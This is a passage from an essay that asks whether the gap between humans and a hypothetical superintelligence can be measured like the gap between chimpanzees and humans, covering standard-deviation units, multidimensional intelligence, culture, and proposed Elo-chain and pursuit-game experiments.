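$$s_{\text{superintelligence}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

If the best human in some profession is one in 10,000, he is about 3.7 standard deviations above the median, and the machine has to be about 11.2 above it. On a normal curve, about one person in $3 \times 10^{28}$ would be that good. No population is large enough to check whether ability still follows the curve that far out, so the number is a convention rather than a measurement.

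The unit also works badly for apes because it depends on how people vary. Placing a chimpanzee on this scale in algebra would require knowing what share of trained people do worse than the chimpanzee. If none ever would, the chimpanzee is infinitely far below the median. The definition therefore gives a size for the upper gap but no usable number for the lower one.

### Many abilities and no single scale

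Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book that the If Anyone Builds It site accompanies, don't think the comparison needs a scale. They point out that human intelligence has many limitations and still put people on the moon. A superintelligence could also have limitations and still far surpass humans. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the same site, gives the example of a brother who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. It would be hard to call either smarter, but if he were better at one thing and she at two thousand, it would be silly to insist they were equally smart.

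The count depends on how one divides up skills, since 2,000 kinds of arithmetic problem might be one skill or 2,000. But when a comparison is lopsided, the same person comes out ahead under most ways of dividing and weighting skills. Suppose the sister leads by the same amount at each of 2,000 skills and her brother leads by that amount at one. He comes out ahead only if his one skill carries more than half of the total weight.

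This reply supports a ranking but doesn't give the size of the gap, and it assumes that we can compare a lead in music with a lead in novels. If the brother's lead were a thousand times as large as each of his sister's, giving his skill about a thousandth of the total weight would put him ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a size for their practical argument that AI will eventually surpass humans at skills of immense importance. But they say only that a qualitative gap "could still open up", and the existence of one such gap below humans doesn't show how large a gap above them would be.

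In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against a single scale of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they argue that there is no one right way to list or weight the huge number of possible goals and environments. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 under one model of intelligence and a very different score under an equally plausible one. They also ask why, if apes have general intelligence, humans should be the standard for it.

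They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few humans would make, even within one domain. KataGo fits this description well. If they are right, the argument from definitions may be about a machine that will never exist, one that is efficient relative to humanity in every domain.

Someone who accepts all this could reply that weaknesses matter only when the other side can find and use them. People learned to beat KataGo only after a machine had found a method they could copy. If the claims about Ayumu hold up, chimpanzees remember numerals better than humans do, but this human weakness has not given chimpanzees any control over what happens to their forests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that changes invisible to people can fool image classifiers. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans are unintelligent.

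So a strange machine could still win. But the objection does rule out a single number for the upper gap, and for the lower gap as well, since apes and humans also differ along many dimensions.

### Concepts that apes lack

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding rejects the analogy for a different reason. He argues that humans made two advances over chimpanzees that nobody can repeat. They went from having no symbolic language to having one in which they can do physics, and from having no cumulative technology to having a great deal. Later improvements can only extend these advances. For example, physicists can already predict the motions of the planets accurately, so a superintelligence could improve the predictions only slightly, a much smaller step than going from no physics to physics.

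It would follow that humans can understand any smarter agent in a way that apes can't understand humans. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks that people could calculate how much computing a computer the size of a solar system could do over the life of its star, and could use game theory to describe competition inside it.

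In relational terms, Vinding and Naam claim that humans can set limits on what a stronger party will achieve. Some of these limits are very secure. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. If no signal can travel faster than light, a superintelligence on Earth that sends a message there will wait more than eight years for an answer. A chimpanzee can't set a limit of this kind on anything people do.

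A limit on what is physically possible is usually far too loose to help with a particular decision. Knowing the speed of light, for example, doesn't help anyone predict whether a machine could talk a guard into opening a door. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero knew every rule of chess and exactly what the program's goal was, but they still missed three-quarters of its moves in the first set of puzzles. A person in the eleventh century had language and could reason abstractly, but couldn't have told from a sketch that an air conditioner would work. Vinding can answer that modern physics is far more complete than medieval physics, which makes a similar surprise less likely in physics. He has less reason to be confident about psychology or computer security.

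Vinding also argues from chess ratings that the human range is wide. He puts the best human nearly 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below the best possible program, which he rates at around 3,600. That ceiling looks doubtful now that some engine lists rate Stockfish above it, although engine and human ratings use different scales. Chess also has a definite best result for each position, but it is unclear whether skill at designing medicines or persuading people has a ceiling anywhere near the best humans.

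A related view is that AI will solve problems faster than humans do, but won't solve any that humans never could. One participant in an online discussion grants that an AI might pursue several lines of thought at once, hold more in memory and become an expert in every field. He accepts that it might do in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries. But he doubts that the gap between AI and humans would resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose society will never solve many problems that humans can unless the species evolves. He thinks that a mind with a universal language has no higher level to reach.

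Another participant replies that no language has been shown to be universal. A notation can express whole numbers of any size but not fractions, and people who had never conceived of fractions wouldn't notice anything missing. A third participant asks what would have made anyone say, before humans took over the world, that human language was different in kind from an ape's and not just somewhat better.

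Speed alone can also be enough when there is a deadline. A machine that works a thousand times as fast as a research team would finish the team's ten-year project in under four days. For anyone who needs the result within a week, the team's ability to finish eventually makes no difference. *Superintelligence 5* adds that each form of superintelligence could lead to the others, so a machine that was only fast at first might design one that was better in kind.

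An experiment could partly separate speed from quality. Researchers would give people a machine's answer and as much time as they wanted to study it. If people came to see why the answer was right, the machine's advantage would be in finding it. The gap would look more like one of quality if people still couldn't understand the answer, much as a chimpanzee can't understand a physics textbook.

### Which gap should the analogy use?

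The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is only one case. Chimpanzees don't control leopards, which sometimes kill them, although the same argument about intelligence should apply to that pair. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the ecosystem. Humans may have won because they crossed some threshold, and it is an open question whether there is another between humans and a superintelligence.

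One reply is that the leopard has an advantage in teeth and claws. The chimpanzee's greater intelligence may not make up for this, just as a chess engine's greater skill may not make up for playing without a queen. On this account, more intelligence always helps, but a small lead is not always enough to win.

If dominance grows steadily with the intelligence gap, the size of the gap is what matters. If there is a threshold, a machine slightly ahead of humans but past the threshold could dominate them, while one much further ahead but short of it could not. Comparing leopards and chimpanzees can't show which explanation is right, because both species are on the same side of the only threshold anyone has proposed.

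A commenter on the post adds that many real contests are unlike chess because both sides can lose. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a clever opponent, whose best remaining choice is to swerve. This tactic takes little intelligence, but the clever driver can use it too and may think of it first.

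### One ape or a whole species

Several commenters on the post attribute the human lead to culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations. One of them estimates that humans appeared about 200,000 years ago, began farming about 12,000 years ago and developed modern-style writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. On these dates, humans had no farms for 94% of their history. For most of that time, the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees was much smaller than it is now, although the brains were presumably much the same as today's.

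One commenter goes further, claiming that an individual human and an individual chimpanzee are about equally intelligent, and that a child raised without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. If culture explained the whole difference, a chimpanzee raised among people should learn what a child learns. Vinding, who also gives culture most of the credit, lists the ability to learn language among the mental differences between individual humans and chimpanzees. Another commenter notes that early humans already depended on cooking and other food preparation that they had to learn from each other. The capacity for culture is therefore part of the gap between individuals, even if its results took a very long time to accumulate.

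A fair comparison has to treat both gaps alike. If one ape faces one person without tools or schooling, then one unaided person should face one copy of a machine. Even this is hard to arrange, because language models learn from text that millions of people wrote. A model that outdoes one person is partly drawing on what other people know. A commenter suggests that someone in 1950 with today's methods and computers might have achieved little, because there was no internet to train on.

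If whole species compete rather than individuals, the upper gap becomes much harder to open. Chimpanzees pass on and accumulate so little knowledge that all of them together know little more than one does, whereas humans together have libraries, laboratories and markets. A machine might therefore be as far above any one person as a person is above an ape, without being nearly as far above humanity. The definition of a superintelligence as efficient relative to everyone sets this higher standard.

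But humanity is not an ideal team. *Superintelligence 5* says that organisations tend to move more slowly than the people in them. A commenter there reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames poor organisation. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Either way, eight billion people are much less than eight billion times as capable as one, and a machine whose copies cooperated better could overtake humanity without being much cleverer than one person.

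### Measuring past saturation

A better experiment to fill in the missing numbers would first need a contest that apes, people and machines can all enter, but the two gaps require different kinds of game. If a game is simple enough for an ape, people may already play it almost perfectly, which leaves a machine little room to do better. In matching pennies, for example, even the strongest opponent has no advantage over a player who can choose at random. If a game is deep enough to separate machines from people, an ape probably can't learn it.

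Hernández-Orallo concludes that a universal test would have to be adaptive, adjusting its difficulty to whoever takes it. Such a test must also do more than give everyone a score. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) reports that the first trials of such a test could score both humans and simple learning programs on the same tasks, but the scores did not properly reflect the supposed difference in their intelligence.

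One candidate is a pursuit game, in which one player chases another around a grid. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) examines a game of this type along with matching pennies and Pac-Man. Apes could play on a small board, while people and machines used larger ones with more obstacles. Taking turns would remove the advantage of fast reflexes. The handicap would be a head start, measured in squares.

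Suppose an ape and a person break even on the small board when the ape gets six squares, and a person and a machine break even on the large board when the person gets six. The gaps would be equal only if a square were worth the same on both boards and at both levels of play. Chess gives little reason to expect this, since a knight seems to be worth far more between strong players than between beginners. Having some people play on every board would help convert the value of a square on one board into its value on another, but the conversion might not hold for apes or machines.

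The other way to avoid saturation is to use a chain of intermediate players. These could be children of different ages between an adult and an ape, or versions of a strong program limited to less search between that program and a person. Each player would need to beat the next one often, but not always.

Programs would need to play many games, but the number is manageable. If neighbours are 100 Elo points apart, about 600 games without draws measure each difference with a standard error of 15 points. A chain of 20 such steps would take 12,000 games and measure a gap of 2,000 points with a standard error of about 66, provided that the errors are independent. A consistent error is worse, because overestimating every step by five points would overestimate the whole gap by 100. Children and apes could not play nearly as many games, so their part of the chain would be much less precise.

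The steps in the chain also have to add up to the gap between its ends. Researchers could check this by matching players two steps apart. If each step is 100 points, the stronger player should score 76%. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, propose another ranking system that predicted results in real games significantly better than Elo did. A study that got similar gaps from both systems would be more convincing than one that relied on Elo alone.

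The measured gap may also depend on which players are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies of a player can quickly make Elo's predictions worse, so a pool with ten versions of one program could produce a different gap from a pool with one version. Researchers should fix the pool before they see any results, then repeat the analysis with some players left out.

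Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also point out that measuring how well someone handles intelligent opponents is circular, because one must first know which opponents are intelligent. One proposed solution is to start with a rough mixture of players, give more weight to those who do well, and repeat with the new mixture. But a player can be good against one kind of opponent and poor against another. In their example, a lion is well prepared to predict the movements of zebras but may do worse with other prey. The study would need many kinds of opponent and equal practice for every player, and it should record predictions and useful advice as well as wins.

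Another option is to count how much practice a player needs to learn a task. This measure doesn't saturate as long as every player eventually learns the task. A participant in an online discussion cites a 1960s experiment in which subjects had to pick the odd object out of a group. Chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The children needed 550 fewer trials than the chimpanzees and 622 more than the best humans, so the two gaps are about the same size when measured by subtraction. The second gap is much larger when measured by division, because the children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees, while the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children. Comparing the gaps therefore requires justifying the unit, even when every player has a number.

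A successful study could compare the gap between apes and humans with the gap between humans and the strongest machine that took part, but only in one game and for the parties it named. Estimating the gap between that machine and a superintelligence would require a forecast.
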